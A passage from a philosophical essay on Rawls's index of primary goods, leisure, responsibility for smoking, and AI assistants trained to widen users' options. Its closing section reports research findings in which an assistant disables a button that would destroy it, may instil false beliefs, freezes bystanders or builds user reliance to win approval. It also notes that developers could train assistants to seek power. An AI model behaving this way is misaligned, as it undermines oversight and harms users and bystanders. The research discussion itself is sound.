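Each person does better in X than in Y on every row, so the conflict with the Pareto principle disappears. But who is least advantaged depends on the reference bundle, since it is Bob if the bundle contains more income and Ann if it contains more free time. Tungodden and Vallentyne reject the method for this reason, arguing that no single reference bundle can be neutral among all the ways people's preferences may differ.

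The method also requires officials to know how people rank bundles. Tungodden and Vallentyne think this is not a major obstacle, since behaviour is evidence of what people prefer and brain scans may one day provide more. Rawls wanted a measure that citizens could check more easily. Ann might also choose differently if she knew her tax bill depended on her choices.

### The Malibu surfer

Rawls's simplest version of the difference principle covers only income and wealth, so it needs no weights for combining different goods. But people usually get income by giving up free time, so this version may transfer money from someone who works long hours to someone who earns the same hourly wage but works fewer hours. Rawls considered an extreme case in *Justice as Fairness*, where he asked whether the least advantaged are people who live on welfare and surf all day off Malibu.

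Rawls thought not, because his theory concerns citizens who are willing to do their part in the work of society if the terms are fair. He suggested building this into the difference principle either by assuming that everyone works a standard day or by adding leisure to the primary goods. If a standard day is eight hours, a full-time worker has sixteen hours of leisure and someone who does not work has eight more. Rawls proposed to treat those extra eight hours as equivalent to the index of the least advantaged people who work a standard day.

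Suppose that the lowest-paid full-time workers earn 80 for a standard eight-hour day. The surfer's eight extra hours of leisure then count as 80, so he has the same index as they do and no claim to support. Rawls concluded that surfers must somehow support themselves. If each hour of leisure counts equally, at 10, someone who earns 120 for twelve hours also has an index of 80, because she has four hours less leisure than the standard. The adjustment looks fair in her case, since without it she would count as 50 percent better off than the eight-hour worker only because she works 50 percent longer.

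Rawls thought that leisure was reasonably easy to measure and that society could count it without relying on any particular religious or moral doctrine. He added that society would have to make sure that worthwhile jobs were generally available. Otherwise the index would count a laid-off welder's eight unwanted free hours as leisure. He also thought that the index could include developed natural talents, or even physical pain, but that it was much better to leave these out and rely on facts that anyone can readily check.

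In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued for an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thought it unfair to add leisure to the primary goods, because a liberal theory should be neutral among ideas of the good life and should not favour people who want income over people who want free time.

The value that Rawls puts on the surfer's leisure strengthens this complaint. Suppose that employers pay the lowest-paid workers 50 a day and the government adds 30 from taxes on the rich. The surfer's eight hours of leisure count as 80, though no employer would pay him more than 50 for them. If the government raises the supplement to 50, his hours count as 100, though his own situation hasn't changed. However much the society gives its least advantaged workers, the surfer never falls behind them on the index,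 so he never gets a share.

Van Parijs's alternative resembles Dworkin's island auction. He argued that everyone has an equal claim to resources that nobody now alive produced, such as land and much inherited wealth, and that scarce jobs belong among these resources. When there is unemployment, people with good jobs have an advantage, since others would gladly do the same work for the same pay and conditions, and often for less. A tax on this advantage can fund an equal income for all. The surfer gets it too, because he leaves his share of the jobs to people who want them.

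David Piachaud objected that Van Parijs overlooks the difference between people who can't find work and people who don't want it. *A response to "Citizen's Income"* (2017) replies that Van Parijs had explained why both groups are entitled to the payment. He argued that neither group has its share of the available jobs, and that the reason doesn't matter. Piachaud's distinction still seems relevant to how much each person is owed, because the laid-off welder lacks both the income and the work she wants, while the surfer already has what he wants most.

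Rawls has a better reply in his account of production. He assumes that without cooperation there would be nothing to distribute, and he treats the difference principle as a principle of reciprocity among people who produce things together. The surfer takes no part in production, so he has only a weak claim to other people's wages. He has a stronger claim to a share of what nobody earned, such as the coast, which the people who own houses on it didn't make either. This would justify paying him something, but perhaps not enough to live on, because the value of land also depends on other people's work.

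### Whether any weights are neutral

Rawls and Van Parijs in effect disagree about how much weight the index should give leisure, and any weight favors some ways of life over others. A surfer who chooses not to work ranks as poor and gets support if leisure counts for nothing, but ranks as comfortable and gets none if it counts for a lot.

Giving a good a heavy weight usually hurts the people who love it. If officials use Ann's weights in X, Bob is the least advantaged, with 18 to her 42, so the difference principle favours him. Ann loses when everyone adopts her values because she already has a lot of what she values, as people with some choice of job tend to. Putting more free time in the reference bundle has the opposite effect, making Ann count as worse off in the table above.

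The market does not supply a neutral price for leisure. We could value an hour of someone's free time at what that person could earn in it. A surgeon who took Wednesdays off would then rank as very rich even if she lived modestly, and if she were taxed on that basis, she might have to work on Wednesdays to pay. This is close to what Dworkin called the slavery of the talented. If we instead value everybody's hour at the lowest wage, her day off counts the same as the lowest-paid worker's, though she gives up far more income to take it.

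Rawls said that primary goods are fair to free and equal citizens, but denied that they strike a fair balance between the conceptions of the good found in a society. On this view, giving weight to leisure in the index can be fair even though surfers do worse as a result, provided that the reason for it doesn't depend on thinking less of surfing. Reciprocity is such a reason, because a citizen can admire the surfer's life and still ask why the surfer should share in what others produce.

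But officials who apply this reason have to decide which hours count as leisure, and it is harder to do that without judging how people live. A woman who leaves her job to look after her mother has eight more hours a day without paid work, as the surfer does, but most people would say that she is doing her part in the work of society. A volunteer lifeguard at Malibu probably is too, and a hermit who prays all day for his neighbours thinks he does more for them than anyone else.

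## Smokers and public health care: responsibility when shares are unfair

Rawls thought the surfer should support himself because he had chosen not to work. A smoker with lung cancer has also made choices, and some people conclude that he should pay for his own treatment, or at least wait behind patients who never smoked. Like the bean eater, those patients could complain that they are paying for someone else's habit.

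Unlike old claret, cigarettes do most of their damage among people with small shares. A study of nearly 600,000 deaths of men aged 35 to 69 in Britain, Canada, the United States and Poland attributed over half of the difference in risk of death between the highest and lowest social strata to smoking (Cancer Research UK, *Smoking to blame for more than half of difference in mens mortality*, 2006). The researchers estimated smoking's effect indirectly, from each group's lung cancer deaths. Kniess cites a lower figure from Michael Marmot's studies of British civil servants, in which all aspects of lifestyle together explained less than a third of the social gradient in mortality. The two groups are not very comparable, since even the lowest-ranking civil servants had steady jobs. But if smoking explains even part of the gap, a rule that made smokers pay for their own care would fall most heavily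 on people who are already badly off.

Poorer people may also have more reason to smoke and find it harder to stop. Kniess describes research showing that families and social classes pass on habits from an early age, and that some women on low incomes smoke to cope with money worries and caring for others. We need some way to take these influences into account when deciding whether smokers should bear the costs of smoking.

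### Roemer's types

In 1993 John Roemer proposed a way to do this without first solving the problem of free will. He restates the general method in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer 2024).

1. Choose the advantage to be studied, such as income or life expectancy.
2. List the circumstances that affect it and that people did not choose. Roemer's example uses sex, race, rural or urban background, parents' income and IQ.
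3. Sort people into types, so that everyone in a type has roughly the same circumstances. If the first three circumstances have two possible values each and the other two have four, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 types. In a population of about a million, the average type has about 8,000 members.
4. Rank people within each type. Apart from luck, Roemer attributes the differences within a type to effort, meaning what people consciously did to get the advantage.
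5. Treat people who have the same rank in different types as having made the same effort.

Roemer justifies the last step, which is the least obvious, by arguing that the spread of behaviour within a type is itself a circumstance. A man cannot help belonging to a group in which most people smoke heavily, so we should compare him only with the rest of that group.

Roemer's 1993 examples included a steelworker and a college professor. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson reports Roemer's view that two lung cancer patients who smoked for the median number of years for their types should, other things being equal, get the same help with their costs, even if one smoked for 8 years and the other for 25. Suppose the median is 8 years for professors and 25 for steelworkers, and a public fund pays a percentage of each patient's treatment costs equal to the percentage of their type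 who smoked for longer.

| Rank within type, from least to most smoking | Steelworker's years of smoking | Professor's years of smoking | Paid by the fund towards a cost of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th centile | 10 | 2 | 32,000 |
| 50th centile | 25 | 8 | 20,000 |
| 90th centile | 40 | 25 | 4,000 |

The median steelworker and the median professor each get 20,000. A professor who smoked for 25 years gets only 4,000, because very few people with her advantages smoke that long, which suggests she had more choice about it. A steelworker who stopped after 10 years gets more than a professor who stopped after 8. The payment formula is only an illustration, since Roemer's rule requires equal help for equal ranks but does not set the amount.

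The results depend heavily on which circumstances go on the list. If the list is short, we hold people responsible for the effects of influences that nobody measured, so Roemer wants to include as many circumstances as the data allow. But as Kniess points out, longer lists produce smaller types, and in a type with only one member there is nobody to compare her with. Roemer resists going that far by asking for a theory of how each circumstance causes behaviour. He opposed a collaborator's proposal to count brain scans as circumstances, because every action has a corresponding brain state, including those for which we hold people responsible. He accepts that we must rely on intuition to decide some of what goes on the list.

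He also treats everything a child does before an age of consent, perhaps 16, as a circumstance. This matters a great deal for smoking because many people start in their teens. We would have to compare a woman addicted at fifteen with others addicted at the same age, most of whom may have smoked for decades.

Kniess also objects with a case in which fewer women than men smoke because people used to look down on women who smoked in public. A female professor who smokes as much as her male colleagues then counts as more responsible for her cancer than they are for theirs, because she ignored an unjust convention. Roemer could reply that her rank is evidence of how hard it was for her to avoid smoking, since the convention gave her an extra reason not to start. But it seems wrong to charge her more because society had denied her a liberty that it allowed men.

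A person's rank can also change because of what other people do. If a campaign persuades many steelworkers to quit smoking early, a man who smoked for 25 years may move from the 50th centile to the 80th, and his payment falls from 20,000 to 8,000. The campaign may show that quitting was easier than it had seemed, but it may have reached only the day shift while he worked nights. Jenkins argues in *Effort as Responsibility* that Roemer's comparisons within and between types undermine his claim to measure responsible action. Rank is probably better understood as rough evidence of how much choice people had, and Kniess allows that the method may be useful to policymakers in that way.

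### The charge of abandonment

Under the payment scheme in the table, a professor who smoked for 25 years and has no savings may die because they cannot pay 36,000. Anderson thinks results like this discredit luck egalitarianism. In her best-known example, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. When the ambulance crew learn that he was at fault, they leave him to die at the roadside. On the strict version of luck egalitarianism that she attributes to Eric Rakowski, they do him no injustice. If he survived but lost his sight, the same view would allow the post office to turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone born blind.

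Most luck egalitarians are less strict, but Anderson objects to how they avoid these results. Some would make everyone buy insurance for their own good, and she thinks this amounts to telling citizens that they are too stupid to run their lives. Others would judge how responsible each person really was. She imagines a man who took up smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. Officials would have to decide whether he should have resisted more firmly, given the pressure from his friends, the advertising, the calming effect of cigarettes in combat, and his chances to stop after the war. Anderson considers such judgements intrusive and thinks they would encourage patients to present themselves as helpless.

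Roemer replies that nobody needs to make these judgements in a clinic. He imagines a health ministry that wants rich and poor people to live equally long. Both groups get cancer, only the poor get tuberculosis, and people who smoke or live unhealthily in other ways are more likely to fall ill. The ministry can narrow the gap by dividing its budget differently between the two diseases, while doctors give the same treatment to everyone with the same disease at the same severity. It can learn enough about people's habits from a small random sample of patients. Roemer admits that requiring equal treatment of this kind may rule out some policies that would do more for the poor.

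This answers the complaint about intrusion well. It also avoids abandoning anyone, but only because the ministry no longer charges individual smokers for their choices. The theory still implies it is fair for heavy smokers to die earlier than others of their type, though doctors do what they can for them.

Anderson thinks careless people keep their claim to basic medical care, but she doesn't think society should make good every loss they suffer. A negligent driver may be far more distressed by her son's death in the crash than by an untreated leg injury. In Anderson's view, society still owes her surgery for the leg but no compensation for her grief.

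In *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection*, Knight (2015) considers seven luck egalitarian replies to the objection and accepts three. He rejects the reply that harsh cases would rarely arise in practice because people's backgrounds are so unequal that few misfortunes result purely from choice. He argues that hardly anyone with the negligent driver's upbringing, whatever it was, ends up in the driver's position. This may be right about drivers, but it is less convincing about smokers. If half of all steelworkers smoke for 25 years or more, a steelworker's background very probably contributes to his smoking.

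Knight also rejects guaranteeing everyone a minimum before applying luck egalitarian principles. If the minimum is 100, the guarantee would favour reducing one person from 200 to 100 in order to raise another from 99.9 to 100. He is right that this would be absurd, but a health service can promise to treat lung cancer without promising to spend without limit on tiny improvements.

The most useful of the replies Knight accepts is to share out all luck, including the luck of people who take risks. Suppose ten people smoke the same amount and one gets a cancer that costs 40,000 to treat. All ten made the same choice, with an expected cost of 4,000 each. On Knight's view, each smoker should pay about 4,000, and the sick one should get his treatment. A cigarette tax could collect the money without anyone questioning the patient. Knight makes an exception for people who could not have anticipated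 the risk, which would cover a man who started smoking before doctors knew it caused cancer.

This answers the charge of abandonment, but unlike Roemer's types, it doesn't take account of people's backgrounds. If the steelworker and the professor smoke the same number of packets a year, he pays about three times as much tax over his 25 years as she pays over her 8. Roemer would say that the two were equally responsible. Knight would presumably want to correct for their unequal backgrounds too, but a tax on each packet cannot do this.

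Knight's other two replies reduce a patient's responsibility without removing it. A serious illness may change someone's character so much that it is unfair to hold her fully responsible for what her earlier self did. And since we can't be certain that anyone has free will, we should treat even people who seem clearly at fault as only partly to blame. These arguments may lead to the right treatment, but they make a smoker's claim to it depend on her having changed or on our doubts about free will. Anderson can say more simply that the smoker is a citizen who needs medical care.

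### Fair conditions for choosing

Kniess most closely examines Shlomi Segall's version of luck egalitarianism. Segall holds that people should bear the costs of choices that society could reasonably have expected them to avoid. He would expect campers to leave the slope of an active volcano, but not Californians to move away because of earthquakes. His standard also protects a nurse who catches Ebola while volunteering during an outbreak, since she may have been carrying out a duty that society owed to the sick.

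Segall decides what is reasonable case by case and says he needs no further criterion, but Kniess thinks he does. Many people find it natural to blame someone for overeating but not for dangerous sports, and without a principle we may repeat such prejudices. We also cannot tell by intuition how bad a person's schooling must have been before we stop expecting her to eat well. If we say that only unfair disadvantages should lower our expectations, we need to know which disadvantages are unfair. Segall says they are the ones people could not reasonably have been expected to avoid, which makes his account circular.

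Kniess therefore starts with what society owes its members. To Rawls's primary goods he adds the "social bases of health", the social conditions that affect people's chances of living healthily, such as education, housing and working conditions. People are responsible for the results of an unhealthy life if they have had a fair share of these and the other primary goods. Without that fair share, their choices do not make their worse health fair.

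A luck egalitarian will usually have more sympathy with a rich woman who became addicted to cigarettes as a child and can't stop than with a steelworker who started at thirty, knew the risks and could stop if he tried, because the steelworker had more control. On Kniess's view, if the woman's share was fair and the steelworker's was not, she bears the results of her smoking, but he does not bear the full results of his. Kniess does not think she is to blame. Following Scanlon, he separates blame from who bears the results, and says that people could agree, as part of a fair system, to bear the results even of preferences they can't control.

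This sounds hard on the woman, as Rawls's view was hard on the man who learned to drink claret in his parents' château. One could soften it by saying that a fair society protects children from cigarettes, so if she could buy them at twelve, she did not have fair conditions either. Kniess allows for this when he cites Norman Daniels's point that governments subsidised tobacco growing and failed to regulate tobacco advertising.

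### How definite is the answer?

Kniess's main complaint about Segall's standard was that it is indeterminate, but his own may be too. Suppose the steelworker went to a decent school and earns a reasonable wage, but works night shifts in a stressful plant and lives where every corner shop sells cigarettes. The professor has had better conditions all her life. If justice requires equal social bases of health, the steelworker's share was unfair. If it allows inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, his share may have been fair, in which case his cancer is his own responsibility. Kniess leaves open which standard is right and how much weight health should have against income in the index of primary goods.

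Kniess also criticises theories that hold people responsible once their opportunities reach a decent minimum. He imagines someone in an area with few parks, whose chances to exercise are just above that minimum. It seems unfair to him if this person ends up less healthy than people in better areas. But Kniess allows that a just society may offer unequal chances of health, so the same person could complain about his view. He could answer that the difference principle justifies the inequality to this person, because equal chances would leave the worst-off group with less of other things they need. Theories that require only a decent minimum don't explain why others should have more.

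Even so, Kniess's view has an advantage over Segall's. We can apply it by examining schools, wages, housing and tobacco laws, which affect many people at once and which anyone can investigate, without finding out how much willpower the steelworker had. But we cannot use it to decide what he must pay for until someone defines a fair share. For that decision, Roemer's method is more definite because it gives every smoker a rank, though the rank may be a poor guide to what the smoker deserves.

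### When society has not done its part

Rawls said that citizens should adjust their ends to the means they can expect, but he assumed a society that gives them fair shares of those means. Kniess describes society's responsibility as logically prior to the individual's. The bean eater could refuse to subsidise the wine lover because both already had a fair income. If the wine lover's income is unfairly low, nobody can tell him that his dissatisfaction results only from his taste.

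Suppose that a fair income is 20,000 and a man with a taste for claret gets 15,000. He has a claim to another 5,000, but not to claret, and a bean eater with the same income has the same claim. When society gives people less than their fair share, it owes them the means they should have had, even if they still cannot afford what they want.

Lost health is harder to put right than lost wages. If a man smoked through thirty years of night shifts, paying him the wages he should have received would not repair his lungs. Treatment and help with stopping are closer to what he needs, although they also come late. Denying him treatment could make his share even worse, because people in poor health find it harder to secure other goods, a connection Davies discusses in work on personal responsibility in health care.

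No existing society gives everyone a fair share, but Kniess thinks people can still be responsible for their choices to some degree. The more unfair their conditions were, the less of the burden of those choices they should bear. He compares this with a game whose rules favour some players, where we are less willing to accept the result the more unfair the rules are. The professor may therefore be responsible for her smoking even though the steelworker is not, because an injustice to him need not be an injustice to her. But Kniess allows that she may still have a claim to decent medical care and bear the cost in some other way, perhaps through higher contributions.

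Governments can also encourage people to stop smoking without making them pay if they fail. The steelworker may be able to quit, and telling him so may be useful, even if he had no fair chance to avoid starting. Kniess warns that such campaigns can lead people to overestimate their control, which leaves some frustrated and exposes others to stigma.

None of this excuses people for harming each other. Rawls's division of responsibility concerns the claims that citizens make on shared institutions. A man whose wage is unfairly low has a complaint against society, but he still has no right to fill his daughter's bedroom with smoke, because she did not set his wage.

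The condition is also easy to abuse, because a government that wants to save money on smokers has a reason to declare that everyone's share is fair. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to check one another's shares, and this is just as important when they are judging the government's own performance. If death rates still differ sharply between rich and poor districts, a health minister who proposes to charge smokers for their treatment should first have to explain the difference.

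## AI assistants trained to widen their users' options

A doctor can treat the steelworker's cancer without knowing whether his share of means was fair. Rawls would have agreed, since he meant primary goods only for comparing claims on the basic structure and thought other standards applied to private helpers. His essay in Sen and Williams's collection also mentions teachers, who may consider how hard a pupil has worked when deciding how to guide her.

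An AI assistant that plans a journey or writes code for one person is a private helper too, so Rawls's theory doesn't require it to supply means and leave the choice of ends to the user. Several groups of researchers have nevertheless trained assistants in roughly this way, to widen what the user can do without guessing what she wants. Some of Rawls's reasons support this approach, but others don't apply to a helper that serves one person.

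### Which of Rawls's reasons apply to a private helper

Disagreement about ends still matters when one company supplies the same assistant to many people. The temple builder's brother knows him and may share his faith, but the company's engineers have never met their users, who may include both the Carmelite and the racing driver. If the engineers train the assistant to favour one way of life, it will favour that way of life with every user.

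Respect still matters too. A man who asks an assistant for drawings of his temple does not expect it to assess his theology or order him a square meal instead. But respect requires more of a helper than it required of his fellow citizens. They could respect him and still refuse to pay for his stone, because the money would have come out of their own shares. The assistant can draw his temple with almost no burden on the neighbours, so respecting him as a chooser of ends gives it a reason to help with the end he has chosen.

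An AI assistant mostly doesn't need a measure that any citizen can check, because a user who asks for a route to the coast gains nothing by exaggerating how much she loves the sea. Fair shares also matter less when helping one user doesn't leave less for the next, but they still matter when an assistant uses up something scarce on its user's behalf.

A private AI assistant may therefore learn what its user wants and help her get it, as a good secretary does. The best reason for training it to widen her options is that it could be wrong about what she wants.

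### Counting reachable states

In machine learning, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence which future states come about. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a definition that goes back to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the person's present state, A is a sequence of actions she might take, and S′ is the resulting state. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing her actions reduces our uncertainty about that resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do, not what she usually does.

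If every action has a predictable outcome, a user's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. If she can reach 4 rooms, she has 2 bits. If an assistant opens a door to 12 more, she has 4 bits, even if the new rooms are worthless to her. Unreliable outcomes lower the figure. A lift with two buttons gives her 1 bit if it always goes to the right floor, about 0.53 bits if it goes to the wrong one a tenth of the time, and 0 bits if it picks a floor at random.

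Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal wrongly concludes that she wants B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she is too big to fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The measure therefore captures some of Sen's conversion differences, since a door adds to her empowerment only if she can use it.

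### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Du and colleagues simulated a person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks that were too heavy for her to move. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square she was trying to reach. They ran 100 trials with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if she had not arrived after 1,000 steps. When she started in the centre with a block on each side, the results were:

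| Assistant | Trials in which she reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they moved a block onto the square the user wanted to reach. She then stopped beside it, and without her movements they had no further clues to her goal. The empowerment assistant never failed, but she took nearly twice as long with it as with an assistant that had a short list of possible goals that included hers.

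Du and colleagues also tested human players on *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft down to a marked site. Computing empowerment was too slow, so they rewarded the assistant for the variety of states the craft could end up in. The assistant learned to keep the craft steady, and players landed successfully more often, though the method did not outperform an assistant that was given the site's location.

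Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in more complicated settings. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states given how she actually behaves, rather than the maximum possible. On grids with more blocks, their assistant did much better than Du's, which did worse than one that acted at random. They also tested assistants in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the new assistant, 69.3 with a random one and 5.1 with Du's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were closer, at 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7 in the same order. The other cook was a program trained to imitate people, and the researchers did not test the assistant with real people.

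*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest computer code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the future while she types what anyone could have predicted, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where she has a decision to make. To find that point, they used a language model to estimate the probability of each continuation of a program, and trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability was above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent, and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 95, 90 and 50 percent. The first two together have a probability of about 86 percent and all three about 43 percent, so the assistant learns to stop after the second.

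In tests on 554 programming problems, with another language model simulating the programmer, this training raised the success rate by an average of 192 percent over more conventional fine-tuning. Eighteen people then tried the assistant and an untrained version of the same model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
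| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was statistically significant, but it may show only that programmers like fewer and shorter interruptions. The method also treats a common choice as if there were no choice to make. If nearly all programmers store dates in the same format, the assistant will fill in that format even for a programmer who has a reason to use a different one, and she will have to notice and delete it.

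### Which options count

The twelve worthless rooms add to a person's empowerment because the definition doesn't take into account what states are worth to her. Myers and colleagues proved that effective empowerment over a long enough period sets a minimum for how well people do on average at getting what they want. But their proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. The average therefore includes people whose goal is to be in the broom cupboard, and their success doesn't help a user who wants to be in a different room.

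The number of states also depends on how finely a programmer divides the world. A program that records only which room the user is in counts no new state when she moves a chair. If it also records the position of every chair, one room with a movable chair may offer more states than a whole house without one. As with the index of primary goods, somebody has to decide which differences matter, and the decision will suit some people's ends better than others'.

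Even with a good list of options, this approach would differ from Rawls's. Rawls wanted people to have fair shares of means so that they could use them, and using means often reduces one's options. The temple builder could use his savings for many things until he spends them on stone. An assistant that tries to keep his options as numerous as possible has a reason to slow him down. Myers and colleagues recognise this danger. They note that a family that has a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but that nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. A woman who becomes a nun gives up far more options, and giving them up is part of her purpose in taking the vows.

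Effective empowerment has a different fault. If Sen's rich man always fasts, his behaviour never varies, so it carries no information about what happens next. His effective empowerment over food is zero whether his larder is full or empty, and an assistant trained on this measure would get no reward for filling it. The original definition counts the choice he has, as Sen would. Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum from that definition because an assistant can observe only what a person does, so effective empowerment is much easier to estimate.

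### Who can use the options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from Sen's capability approach and count the goals a person can attain. For each possible goal, they take the probability C that she would reach it if she had it, with a discount for delay. In the version they favour, her power in bits is:

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

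Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. Two goals she is certain to reach give her 1 bit, while four goals she would reach half the time give her 0 bits.

The probabilities allow for human error, so a longer menu can leave a person with less power. Suppose that she is eleven times as likely to pick the item she wants as any other particular item. Leaving out the discount for delay, the two measures compare as follows:

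| Items on the menu | Chance that she picks what she wants | Heitzig and Potham's measure | Original empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.7 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 55% | 1.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 0 bits | 6.6 bits |

An assistant that followed Heitzig and Potham's measure would offer her about ten items, while one that maximised empowerment in the original sense would offer as many as it could.

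Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether a person knows what her actions will do. If a prankster swaps the labels on a lift's buttons, each button still leads to one floor, so the mutual information is unchanged, but a passenger who wants the third floor may end up on the ninth. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes an alternative measure, based on capability, whose value collapses under such permutations.

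People can also lose the ability to use their options while all of them remain open. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she cannot work out the route alone. Oberman writes ε for the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, and models its growth like this:

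new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, ε rises towards two thirds and stays there. As ε rises, the outcomes she can guarantee for herself, whatever the assistant says, get worse or stay the same.

In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser earns approval in each round of a conversation. Simply answering earns the most approval if conversations last fifteen rounds, but building reliance earns the most if they last sixteen. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

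*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, found a meaningful potential for disempowerment in real conversations. It also warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment. This makes the coding study harder to interpret, because its clearest result was about which assistant people would enjoy using. Enjoyment is a measure of welfare, whereas the researchers had set out to widen users' options.

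### Whose options shrink

An assistant that books meeting rooms for a manager gives her more choice about when to meet and her colleagues less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use this example to introduce what they call bystander disempowerment. They say that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it leaves him with less effective empowerment than a reference assistant would. In their experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

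The experiment used 400 small, generated grids, each with a user, a bystander and some boxes. Some assistants were trained to maximise the user's empowerment, and others to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of grids in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
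| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of assistant was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistants that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to stop it. The empowerment assistants modelled his movements as random, so they had less reason to stop him.

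Some assistants did harm by leaving things as they were. When a bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant learned to leave him there because the user never needed that corner. Whether we should blame the assistant depends on what it owes the bystander. A private helper has no general duty to rescue everyone it passes, but moving one box would barely have inconvenienced the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. In 106 grids where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased his empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goals less often. Yang and colleagues admit that the method gives no basis for deciding whose options should come first.

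Heitzig and Potham propose weights that favour the people with the least power. If I is each person's power in bits, they combine everyone's power like this:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × I) over all people)

A higher ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. Suppose eight people have 1 bit each and ξ is 3. If the assistant takes away one person's only bit, nothing it gives the other seven can make up for the loss. As ξ rises further, the rule approaches maximin, applied to power instead of primary goods. Rules like this raise the question of fair shares again, even for a private helper. A manager who pays for an assistant can reasonably expect it to put her first, as a client expects of a lawyer, but her colleagues also need somewhere to meet.

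Heitzig and Potham have so far worked only with theory and small models, and some of their results are less reassuring. The assistant would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people can do more with its help, but it would usually leave a pause button working. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. It would hand over something dangerous only if it estimated that the person very probably wouldn't harm herself with it, and it would be even more reluctant if she might harm others.

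Developers can also use the same measure for other purposes. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), found that more empowered agents tend to perform better at tasks such as using websites. A developer might therefore want to train an assistant to increase its own empowerment, but Ellis and colleagues warn that such an assistant would seek power in general. Myers and colleagues add that someone could change a sign in the formula and train an assistant to reduce the empowerment of political opponents.

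### Modelling what people value

One response to the worthless rooms is to count only options that could matter to somebody's life. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, do this with a model based on Sen's work and Martha Nussbaum's:

b = f(x; s, c)

In this formula, x lists a person's resources, s the relevant conditions of her society, and c her own characteristics. The function f is the way she chooses to use her resources, and b lists what she is then able to do and be. Her freedom is the set of all the lists b she could bring about by choosing differently. An older woman with strong legs can use a two-storey house as safe shelter, but the same house becomes less safe for her as her legs weaken. A stairlift would add to her freedom, but a door to twelve empty rooms would do so only if some plausible plan of life gave her a use for them.

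London and Heidari hold that real assistance helps a person to advance her plan of life and respects her rights, including a claim to a basic minimum in several separate areas of life. They use the model to distinguish assistance from deception, exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism. They criticise an earlier model, in which a robot helps a human with any goal the human sets, for counting too much as assistance, because the goal may be trivial or the means may be wrong.

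London and Heidari are right about the means, but it is harder to say who should judge whether a goal is trivial. A gardener who wants to grow the world's largest marrow would object if an assistant told him that this was no meaningful benefit. Heitzig and Potham object on more practical grounds that the model requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people and a list of fundamental capabilities that is difficult to compile. London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and it serves that purpose well. They do not intend anyone to turn it into software that checks itself.

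In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) want both AI systems and the institutions around them to respond to what people value. They argue that existing methods lose information about those values. A recommendation system reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to a measure of engagement, which the company reduces to a count of daily users and the market to quarterly revenue. A record of someone's preferences cannot show whether she keeps scrolling because she cares about her friends or because she can't stop. Instructions written in ordinary language are richer, but the paper argues that they lack the structure needed to reason reliably about values.

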